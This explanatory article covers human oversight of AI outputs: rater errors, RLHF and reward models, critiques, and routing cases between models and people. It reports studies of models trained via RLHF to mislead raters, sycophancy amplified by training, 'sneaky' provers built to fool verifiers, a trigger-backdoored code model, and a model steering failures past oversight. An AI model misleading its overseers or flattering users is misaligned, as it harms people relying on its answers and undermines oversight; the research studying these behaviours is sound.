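# Choosing which AI outputs and critiques human overseers see, and how to show them

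## What overseers are asked to judge, and where their judgement fails

In human oversight of AI systems, people judge what the systems produce, which may be an answer, a program, an argument or the transcript of a long series of actions. The person who judges is called an overseer, or a rater when a developer collects the judgements as labels. Developers use these judgements to train models, compare them, and catch harmful behaviour in systems already in use. But a model writes far more than anyone can read, and much of it is hard to judge even after a close reading. How well oversight works therefore depends a good deal on which outputs the overseer sees and what is shown with them.

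*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a rater with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. The program had to work out whether a cinema clerk who starts without any change can serve a whole queue in order, when a ticket costs 25 rubles and each person holds a single 25, 50 or 100 ruble note. Nothing in the code looked likely to crash, and it passed all five test cases that the rater made up. But the exercise came from a benchmark with its own tests, about 34 per problem on average, and these showed that the program was wrong. Another program passed four tests that its rater made up, which left the rater completely sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The inputs that break such a program may therefore be common, even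 though a person in a hurry rarely thinks of them.

### Where the judgements go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of turning judgements into training. A rater sees a prompt *x* with two answers, *y₁* and *y₂*, and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an output. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the common assumption behind the fit, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers *y₁* depends only on the difference between two scores:

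P(*y₁* preferred to *y₂*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(*x*, *y₁*) − r(*x*, *y₂*)]))

Fitting means choosing the scores r that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the next step, optimisation, as a loop: the language model generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Best-of-n uses the same reward model but takes less compute and leaves the language model unchanged. The developer samples n outputs for a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score.

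The formula also shows how a rater's weakness gets into the model. Suppose raters pick the more assured of two equally correct answers 70% of the time. The assured answer's fitted score will then be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and optimisation will push the model towards an assured tone on every prompt where it can. Purely random mistakes do much less harm, because they shrink the gaps between scores without reversing the order.

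Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score an automatic stand-in for that person assigns. Training raises the score directly, and raises correctness and approval only to the extent that they rise with it. For the programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Passing them correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters correlated with one another (0.63), while correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

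RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert places it alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can verify. People are left to judge the outputs that no program can check, where wrong verdicts are also hardest to notice.

Judgements made in evaluation affect what developers believe about a model but don't change the model. Mistakes that affect two models equally roughly cancel out when the models are compared, but a preference for one model's style can decide the ranking. Wen and colleagues point to the ratings that companies take from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, often after about a minute. A developer who checks a few outputs may approve the same wrong answers as other evaluators.

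In monitoring, errors can't be averaged out over many judgements, because a person looks at one action by one system, typically after an automatic filter has flagged it, and decides whether to let it go ahead. A false alarm wastes some work, but a false approval may allow the harm that monitoring is meant to prevent. The Alignment Team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also worries that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where the failures occur. Guarantees in learning theory typically cover all but a small fraction ε of cases and treat the failures as randomly scattered. Supervision that is right 99% of the time could be good enough to train a pleasant assistant but close to useless against a model that can steer its worst actions into the remaining 1%.

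### Why careful people misjudge

Lack of effort explains little of this. In Wen and colleagues' other task, raters had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a text of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a model's argument for one of the answers alongside. They used the full three minutes, but even when the arguments came from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On programs from the corresponding pre-RLHF model, raters used nine of their ten minutes and were wrong 31% of the time.

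Those are the raters' error rates before RLHF. The study became well known for finding that RLHF raised them further. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of that rise to faults in the training set-up, such as stories cut off so early that the model could not have found the answer. They did not repeat the study with people, and their objection is to the effect of the training, so it does not much affect the earlier error rates.

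Raters who are short of time check less carefully. In a pilot, the programming raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with no large numbers or long strings, and they often began by scanning for familiar mistakes such as reading past the end of a list. Psychologists call it satisficing when people stop searching at the first acceptable result. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list satisficing among the distortions in human feedback, along with anchoring, where a first number pulls later estimates towards it, and context effects, where an irrelevant alternative changes which of two options people prefer. They add that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text.

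More time would not make up for missing expertise. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes knowledge of both medicine and law. They expect some questions to need more areas of expertise than any one person has. Overseers also usually can't see the consequences of an output before they judge it. The cinema rater could at least run the program, whereas someone who only reads code often can't tell what it will do. Irving and Askell also give the example of a new transit system, which nobody can run before judging the plan.

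Overseers can also defer to a model because they believe it probably knows better. That belief is reasonable when the model is usually right, which makes it hard to correct for. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those with very low accuracy and in particular those who agreed blindly with the model. The study's error rates therefore come from people screened for deference, and an unscreened pool might well do worse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same risk for raters who have an AI assistant to help them judge. If the assistant gives them an answer with a persuasive explanation, they might defer to it every time, in which case they add nothing to the judgement.

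Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly for work that people cannot efficiently judge. The term also covers methods that try to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably, often with the help of other models. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean just handling a large number of inputs.

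### The problem as one of design

Irving and Askell drew attention to the human side of AI oversight in 2019. They argued that if people answered every question about what they want reliably and accurately, the only uncertainty left would be about the machine learning. But people don't, and different ways of asking will interact differently with their biases. Measuring these effects requires experiments, so they called on social scientists to run them, with people playing the part of the AI systems because the language models of the day could not yet argue a case. They also suggested that when a person cannot give the right answer, it could be defined as roughly the answer that person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in noticing their own biases. They conceded that this idea is subtle when applied to actual people, and they expected some disagreements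 to remain even under those conditions.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, describes the problem of training a model on the judgements of people who know less about the task than it does. The model produces outputs whose quality someone could in principle establish, though perhaps not immediately. Raters state which outputs they prefer, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and perhaps with advice from other AI systems that are also less expert than the model. Their judgements are then used to train it. The agenda treats how to eventually get good outputs this way as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants still bring about a good result. On this view, researchers take the raters' fallibility as given and work on the procedure, such as whether to weight answers by confidence, pool several raters' answers,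 let raters talk to each other first, or let them question the model.

The Alignment Team has sketched an approach that assumes people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, rather than that their errors are unbiased. The aim is to build a procedure that detects when that many errors could flip its conclusion, and then reports uncertainty. This is still a large assumption about people, as the team admits, but it is weaker than the usual one.

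Anyone who builds such a procedure has to decide separately which cases the overseer sees, what help comes with them, and how to present both. For the cinema program, a developer first has to pick it out of thousands of outputs. The rater might then get a critique (a written statement of what is wrong) or a queue of customers that makes the program fail. The critique can come with or without a verdict and a confidence score, and the rater can see it before or after forming an opinion. Getting one of these decisions right does not make up for getting another wrong, since even an excellent critique doesn't help if no one looks at the faulty program.

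### Counting the errors

When the task is to find faults, rejecting a faulty output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, or "false approval", and rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. An assistant complicates the count, since an overseer may reach a wrong verdict because of the assistant or despite it. In a hypothetical example, a rater judges 200 outputs, 80 of them faulty, and a comparable rater judges the same 200 with an assistant that proposes a verdict on each.

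| The output is | The assistant calls it | Cases | Errors by the rater alone | Errors with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | faulty | 60 | 24 | 6 |
| faulty | sound | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| sound | sound | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| sound | faulty | 20 | 4 | 11 |

Alone, the rater scores 48 hits, 32 false approvals and 24 false alarms, for an accuracy of 72%. With the assistant, false approvals fall to 20 and accuracy rises to 80.5%. The gain comes entirely from cases where the assistant was right. Errors in those cases fall from 44 to 14, and the remaining 14 are under-reliance. Where the assistant was wrong, errors rise from 12 to 25, and that rise is over-reliance. At these rates, the assistant improves the rater's accuracy only if it is wrong on fewer than about 37% of cases. This limit matters because developers tend to pass people the hard cases, on which an assistant is also more likely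 to be wrong.

The definitions follow Jain and colleagues. Over-reliance compares the assisted rater with an unassisted one, but under-reliance has no such baseline and counts every error the rater still makes when the assistant is right. Both measures sort cases only by the assistant's final verdict. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant may collect good evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who uses that evidence well has relied on the assistant without being misled.

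The error rate also depends on the denominator. The unassisted rater here approves 40% of the faulty outputs, and 25% of the outputs the rater approves are faulty. If prevalence, the share of outputs that contain a fault, fell to 1%, as it might in monitoring, and the rater approved faulty and sound outputs at the same rates as before, the rater would approve 7,960 out of 10,000 outputs. Only 40 of those would be faulty. That error rate of about 0.5% looks reassuring, but the rater would still have approved 40% of the faulty outputs, and would have flagged 1,980 sound outputs along with the other 60 faulty ones.

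### Finding out what the right answer was

All of these counts require someone to know which outputs were faulty, which Irving and Askell recognized as a problem. The methods are meant for questions with no other source of truth, since developers would train on such a source directly if they had one. But without one, nobody can measure whether the methods work. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge does not.

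Some studies use answers from people in a better position to judge. Jain and colleagues had high-quality raters label 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. Individual raters recruited online matched those labels 75.1% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' study, groups of three to five readers with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading task. Such labels are still human judgements, though made with more care, so a mistake that careful and hurried people both make goes undetected.

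Experimenters can also plant the faults, as OpenAI did when it had people insert bugs into code to test its model CriticGPT. They then know where each fault is, but not whether planted faults resemble the ones that arise unprompted. Some evidence suggests that the two can differ a great deal, though it concerns an automatic detector rather than people. Wen and colleagues tested a method that inspects a model's internal activations. It distinguished faulty programs from sound ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. If Chandna and colleagues are right about how that model was trained, its errors were not entirely natural either.

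Experimenters can also withhold information from the judge. In a game that Irving and Askell built, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The true answer is indisputable, and the judge starts without knowing it. Irving and Askell add that, for a useful test, the false answer must be plausible and the judge must be able to check at least something. Otherwise the debate is like one about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Experiments of this kind are inexpensive and well controlled. But ignorance produced by a hidden photograph or a three-minute limit vanishes once the judge sees the photograph or gets an hour. A layperson's ignorance of biochemistry is harder to remove, and people may not handle the two kinds of ignorance in the same way.

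Sandwiching comes closer to testing people who really lack expertise. It tests whether a person working with a model can match someone with greater expertise. Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022 with people who could consult an unreliable chatbot. UK AISI lists it as a possible approach but cautions that tasks experts can already judge may be unusually easy for every oversight method, and may hide failures that would appear on tasks beyond any expert.

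## What happens when outputs are selected because people approve of them

Best-of-n and RLHF both use human judgements to select outputs, and this selection makes those judgements less trustworthy. A judge's errors may cancel out over a random batch, but the top-rated output will on average be overrated, because an output can get the top rating either by being good or because the judge overestimated it.

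Suppose the judge gives each output a score equal to its true quality plus a judging error. Let quality and error be independent and normal, each with mean zero, and let their standard deviations be *Q* and *E*. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(*Q*² + *E*²). The best of *n* outputs has an expected score of *mₙ* times that, where *mₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, a fraction *Q*²/(*Q*² + *E*²) of any score is quality and the rest is error, so for the winner:

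expected quality = *mₙ* · *Q*² / √(*Q*² + *E*²)

expected error = *mₙ* · *E*² / √(*Q*² + *E*²)

For *n* = 16, *mₙ* is about 1.77. With *Q* = 1, a flawless judge would pick an output with an expected quality of 1.77. If *E* is also 1, the winner's expected quality falls to 1.25 and its expected score is 2.50, so the judge overrates it by a factor of two. If *E* is 2, the expected quality is only 0.79, but the expected score rises to 3.95. The less accurate judge picks a worse output but scores it higher, so a developer who compared the two selection procedures by their winners' scores would choose the worse one.

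Sampling more outputs doesn't change these proportions. With *E* = 2, error makes up four-fifths of the winner's expected score at any *n*. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the expected quality from 0.79 to 1.45 and the expected score from 3.95 to 7.25. The improvement in quality depends on the normal distribution.

### When a few errors are very large

A distribution has heavy tails if very large values, though rare, turn up much more often than under a normal distribution. If judging errors have heavy tails and quality doesn't, an extreme score is usually due to an extreme error.

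As a crude example, suppose a judge scores 99% of outputs perfectly, but the other 1% contain something that adds 10 points to their score regardless of quality. With 16 samples, there is a 15% chance that at least one contains it, and the highest-scoring one has an expected quality of about 1.5. With 100 samples, the chance rises to 63% and the expected quality falls to about 1.1, compared with 2.5 under a perfect judge.

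Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same problem in RLHF. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from the starting model's, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in the reward have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they worry that future sources of reward may not be, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

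### When raters lean the same way

Averaging the scores of *k* independent raters divides the error variance by *k*, but it does not reduce a preference that the raters share. Selecting outputs by their scores amplifies such preferences.

The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than tell the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data from the AI developer Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising outputs to score well with preference models sometimes made them less truthful and more likely to agree with the user.

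Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model. If raters choosing between two otherwise equal answers pick the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time, agreement adds ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, to the reward under the Bradley–Terry model. When training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If the starting model agreed half the time and the answers otherwise score alike, the trained model agrees 60% of the time at β = 1, but 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

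*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that if answers that endorse the user's view already tend to get higher reward, the reward model learns agreement as a feature of good answers, and training amplifies it. The paper also argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because the problem is in the structure of the signal. That seems right for more labels of the same kind, which would only make the estimate of the extra reward for agreement more precise. It is less clear for labels from raters who know the correct answer or get help finding it, since they may favor agreement less.

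The evidence on what causes sycophancy is thinner than the evidence that it exists. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which gives a formal account of the amplification, points out that earlier studies are mostly observational. They often leave it unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or an interaction of the two is responsible. The best-known public case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

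### Approval as pass or fail

Often the overseer just accepts or rejects. Take 1,000 outputs of which half are right, and an overseer who approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of wrong outputs among those approved is

P(wrong | approved) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 100/550 ≈ 18%

Now suppose training makes the wrong outputs more convincing without correcting any of them, so the overseer approves 40% of them. The share of approved outputs that are wrong becomes 200/650, or 31%. Overall approval rises from 55% to 65%, which a developer who tracks approval will record as an improvement.

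Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF does this to people. On 250 questions for each task, the 35 readers and 10 programmers judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct on a five-step scale, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of this same task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

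| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. Counting only questions that both models got wrong, false approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people don't explain the effect. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since programmers spent slightly longer on the later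 programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' comments give some idea of what had changed. Before RLHF, raters could often spot an argument for a wrong answer because, for instance, it defended one option and then drifted into defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments kept to one answer and backed it with invented statistics or with real passages from the story chosen to support it. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters who couldn't follow them relied on testing instead. In one pair, the pre-RLHF program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its rater found the missing condition just by reading the code. The post-RLHF program passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests that its rater wrote.

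Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, and false approvals rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, the explanations became unpersuasive, and raters often said they were unsure. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

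### How far the result holds

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They found that the reward model never saw the story that the questions were about, and that the model in training saw a shortened version of fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough to settle the answer. In the re-run, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time and argued for it whatever the question. In the terms of the derivation above, the score reflected almost no quality, so training could only increase the error.

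They then restored the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the faults in the set-up fully explain the original effect in this setting. However, when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore explain part of the difference.

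The critique weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem statements were also cut off before the end, and a limit of 384 tokens on the model's output may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programming.

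In a reply included in the forum version, Wen and colleagues argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Some raters are in that position, but this doesn't explain why the model in training should be unable to read the story too. That matters because a model that can't find the right answer can earn approval only by sounding right. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence about tasks that are too hard for both the model and the rater, but it provides little evidence about how often RLHF misleads people when the model could have been right. Chandna and colleagues' 72% suggests that in those cases training mostly pushes towards the truth.

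The critics do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products, but they attribute it to optimising for users' reactions, which they distinguish from hired annotators' judgements.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase over the baseline. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words became about 9.8% more frequent, empty rhetoric 6.1%, unverified claims 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) 4.1%. All four also increased substantially on a second benchmark, Marketplace. These figures don't measure whether readers believed the misleading language, so they support only part of what Wen and colleagues reported. Critics trained on human preference may face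 much the same pressure.

### Selecting for outputs that people can check

If approval is unreliable, developers can select for correctness wherever the right answer is known, but this can make outputs harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

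Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that are legible, meaning clear and easy to check. They used a small model as the checker in place of a human reader, and set two formal requirements that real models can only approximate. Completeness requires the honest model's solutions to be correct and the checker to accept them. Soundness requires the checker to reject every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it by a model of the same kind as the honest one.

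The training is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover gets new problems, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
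3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights. A trick that worked in one round should no longer work in the next.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for solutions to the same problem. A solution below the average earns −1, whatever its role. One above the average earns the difference if its correctness fits its role, and loses that amount if it doesn't.

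The game differs from ordinary optimisation against a reward model because the sneaky role searches for wrong outputs with high scores, which selection would otherwise find by accident, and turns them into training examples. OpenAI gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one has correct arithmetic but multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes the father 75.

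Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training before it could fool the verifier. The verifier also got better at best-of-n. In pools where half the solutions were right and half wrong, it more often ranked a correct solution first in later rounds. Training worked well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they can't rule out poorly tuned settings.

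The prover was not trained on human judgements, so the researchers tested separately whether its solutions were easier for people to judge. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements, balanced between right and wrong solutions. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the training rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as on solutions from the untrained prover, which had learned its style from human-written maths, even though the trained prover solved many more problems. The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the result applies to errors from a model trained to give correct solutions.

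The evidence on deliberate deception is weaker. People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but only 10 people took part in this pilot, with a one-minute limit. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the decline is real, the effects of training against a small verifier carry over to people even when the model is trained to deceive the verifier.

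### The price in accuracy

Legible solutions were correct less often. OpenAI reports that the game achieved about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and they suspect that their design inflated it because the prover's written reasoning had to both work out the answer and convince the verifier. They suggest using a separate model for each task.

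*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and it must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator, which sees the true answer, argues for a wrong one. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A model that Kim and Lee trained with roughly the original prover-verifier method got 22.3% right.

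That last figure probably exaggerates the advantage. Kirchner and colleagues found a much smaller loss in accuracy, about 60% against 80% by Kim and Lee's reading. Kim and Lee also concede that their version of the original game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the loss. They ran no test with people and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

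When the jobs are split, the translator has to keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward the more convincing it makes that wrong answer, just as the sneaky translator does. In the experiments, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that a highly convincing translation of a wrong answer loses points, which required them to know which answers were wrong.

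Both versions of the game depend on known answers throughout, and so far both have been limited to grade-school maths. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on such problems will carry over to questions without known answers, but they trained on a single dataset and didn't test this.

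## Deciding which cases a person should judge

When there is no answer key, a developer needs verdicts from people or from another model. A model can rate every output cheaply, and on some tasks it already beats the typical rater. It still makes mistakes that a person would catch, so splitting the cases between the two can give better verdicts than either gives alone. Routing means deciding case by case which of them gives the verdict. The simplest rule goes by the model's confidence:

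1. The model rates every case and attaches a confidence to each rating.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold *T*, the model's rating stands.
3. If the confidence is at or below *T*, people judge the case and their verdict replaces the model's.

If a share *q* of the cases goes to people, then

combined accuracy = (1 − *q*) × (model's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + *q* × (people's accuracy on the cases they receive)

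The first term would be the same if the model judged every case, so the gain from sending some cases to people is *q* times the difference between people's accuracy and the model's on those cases. This improves accuracy only if people are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive, though they can be less accurate overall.

### A test on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues tested this rule on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They trained a model to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. They then took the majority verdict. The confidence was the share of those runs that gave it, so it lay between 0.5 and 1. With 33 runs and a threshold of 0.62, people judge a sentence if the runs split 20 to 13, but the model judges it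 if they split 21 to 12.

In the first experiment, 475 people rated the sentences without assistance, and the majority verdict on each sentence counted as the human answer. A later group saw web evidence the model had collected, but not its conclusions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model right | Unassisted people right | People with evidence right |
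|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 237 (84.5%) |
| above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (about 92%) | not used | not used |
| All, after routing | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The last figure differs from the published 91.3% only by rounding. Unassisted people scored 80.6% on the full set (84.7% in the paper's appendix), so they were worse than the model overall, but they still improved the result.

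The improvement is small, about 31 sentences, and probably slightly overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62. It depends more on having several raters per sentence. Individual unassisted raters in a second round got 67.3% of the 280 sentences right, so using them would give a combined accuracy of only about 88.7%.

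The further rise to 91.3% may be partly due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a third round, when the raters had become more skilled, routing cases to unassisted people reached 90.3%, and routing them to people with evidence reached 90.5%.

### Comparing the model with the person

Researchers studied rules of this kind long before language models. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces abstention to work by Chow in 1970 and describes learning to defer as an extension that passes the case to an outside expert. The best rule defers when the expert's chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the model's.

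A confidence threshold ignores how accurate the rater would be on each case. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about a sentence on basic geography and the same chance on an obscure point of tax law. A rater might be right 90% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. Any threshold above 60% sends both to the rater, although the model should judge the second because it is more likely to be right. The threshold worked for Jain and colleagues because people's accuracy fell less steeply than the model's as the model's confidence declined.

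*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes methods that train the model and the deferral rule together from methods that take a finished model and learn only the rule. Developers who already have a good rating model would want the second kind. To learn where people do better than the model, they need human verdicts on many kinds of case, including some that the finished rule won't send to people. The paper tries to limit the cost of collecting these verdicts. The rule can also go out of date as people's abilities change. Jain and colleagues point out that standard methods treat a person's ability as fixed, but individual raters in the Gemini study improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set between the first and third rounds.

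### Setting the threshold with a margin for error

A developer can choose the confidence threshold using a separate set of cases that people have already judged. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for models that judge which of two outputs is better. The developer sets the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%, and starts from a very high threshold. The procedure counts how often the model and the human majority disagree on cases above the threshold, then calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be given so few cases. With 10 disagreements in 200 cases, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 7.6%. The procedure lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit passes 10%.

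This margin matters in practice. On summaries of Reddit posts, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement and repeated the test on 1,000 random data splits. Taking GPT-4's stated confidence at face value met the target in 42% of runs. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate, without a margin, met it in 47.5%. The full method met it in 90.8%, but it gave a verdict on only 55.7% of cases and left the rest for people to judge, even though it could try up to three models of increasing strength on each case.

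Models can judge more cases without a person when their confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues found that models overestimate how often people will agree with them. Prompting the model once with each of five annotators' example judgements and averaging the results roughly halved the gap between confidence and agreement for GPT-4. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces this method with a learned confidence estimate and reports meeting the target more often on four datasets.

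The guarantee covers the average over all the cases the model keeps, and it holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. A model could meet a 10% error limit overall and still be wrong about most cases of one uncommon kind.

### Finding the comparisons worth a human label

Developers who collect preferences for training face a similar choice, because a model can label most comparisons and people only a few. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for the labels that are probably wrong. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then calculate how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer in each pair. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, while a gap near or below zero suggests that the pair was hard or the label wrong.

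People label pairs from the suspicious end of this ranking. The method automatically reverses the most extreme labels at that end, on the assumption that they are wrong. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the model's labels from the trustworthy end. The cycle then repeats.

On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the reward model's agreement with human choices rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data. On the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. The improvement per human label was 15.9 times as large on the chatbot answers, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries, as when Xu and colleagues picked the pairs at random.

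When the researchers kept the targeted human labels but neither repeated them nor filtered out doubtful model labels, five rounds of training improved agreement by only about one percentage point on each dataset. With both steps, agreement improved by 12.7 and 9.0 points on the two datasets. Some of the method's advantage over random selection may therefore come from what it does with the labels after people supply them.

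### How many reviews an average needs

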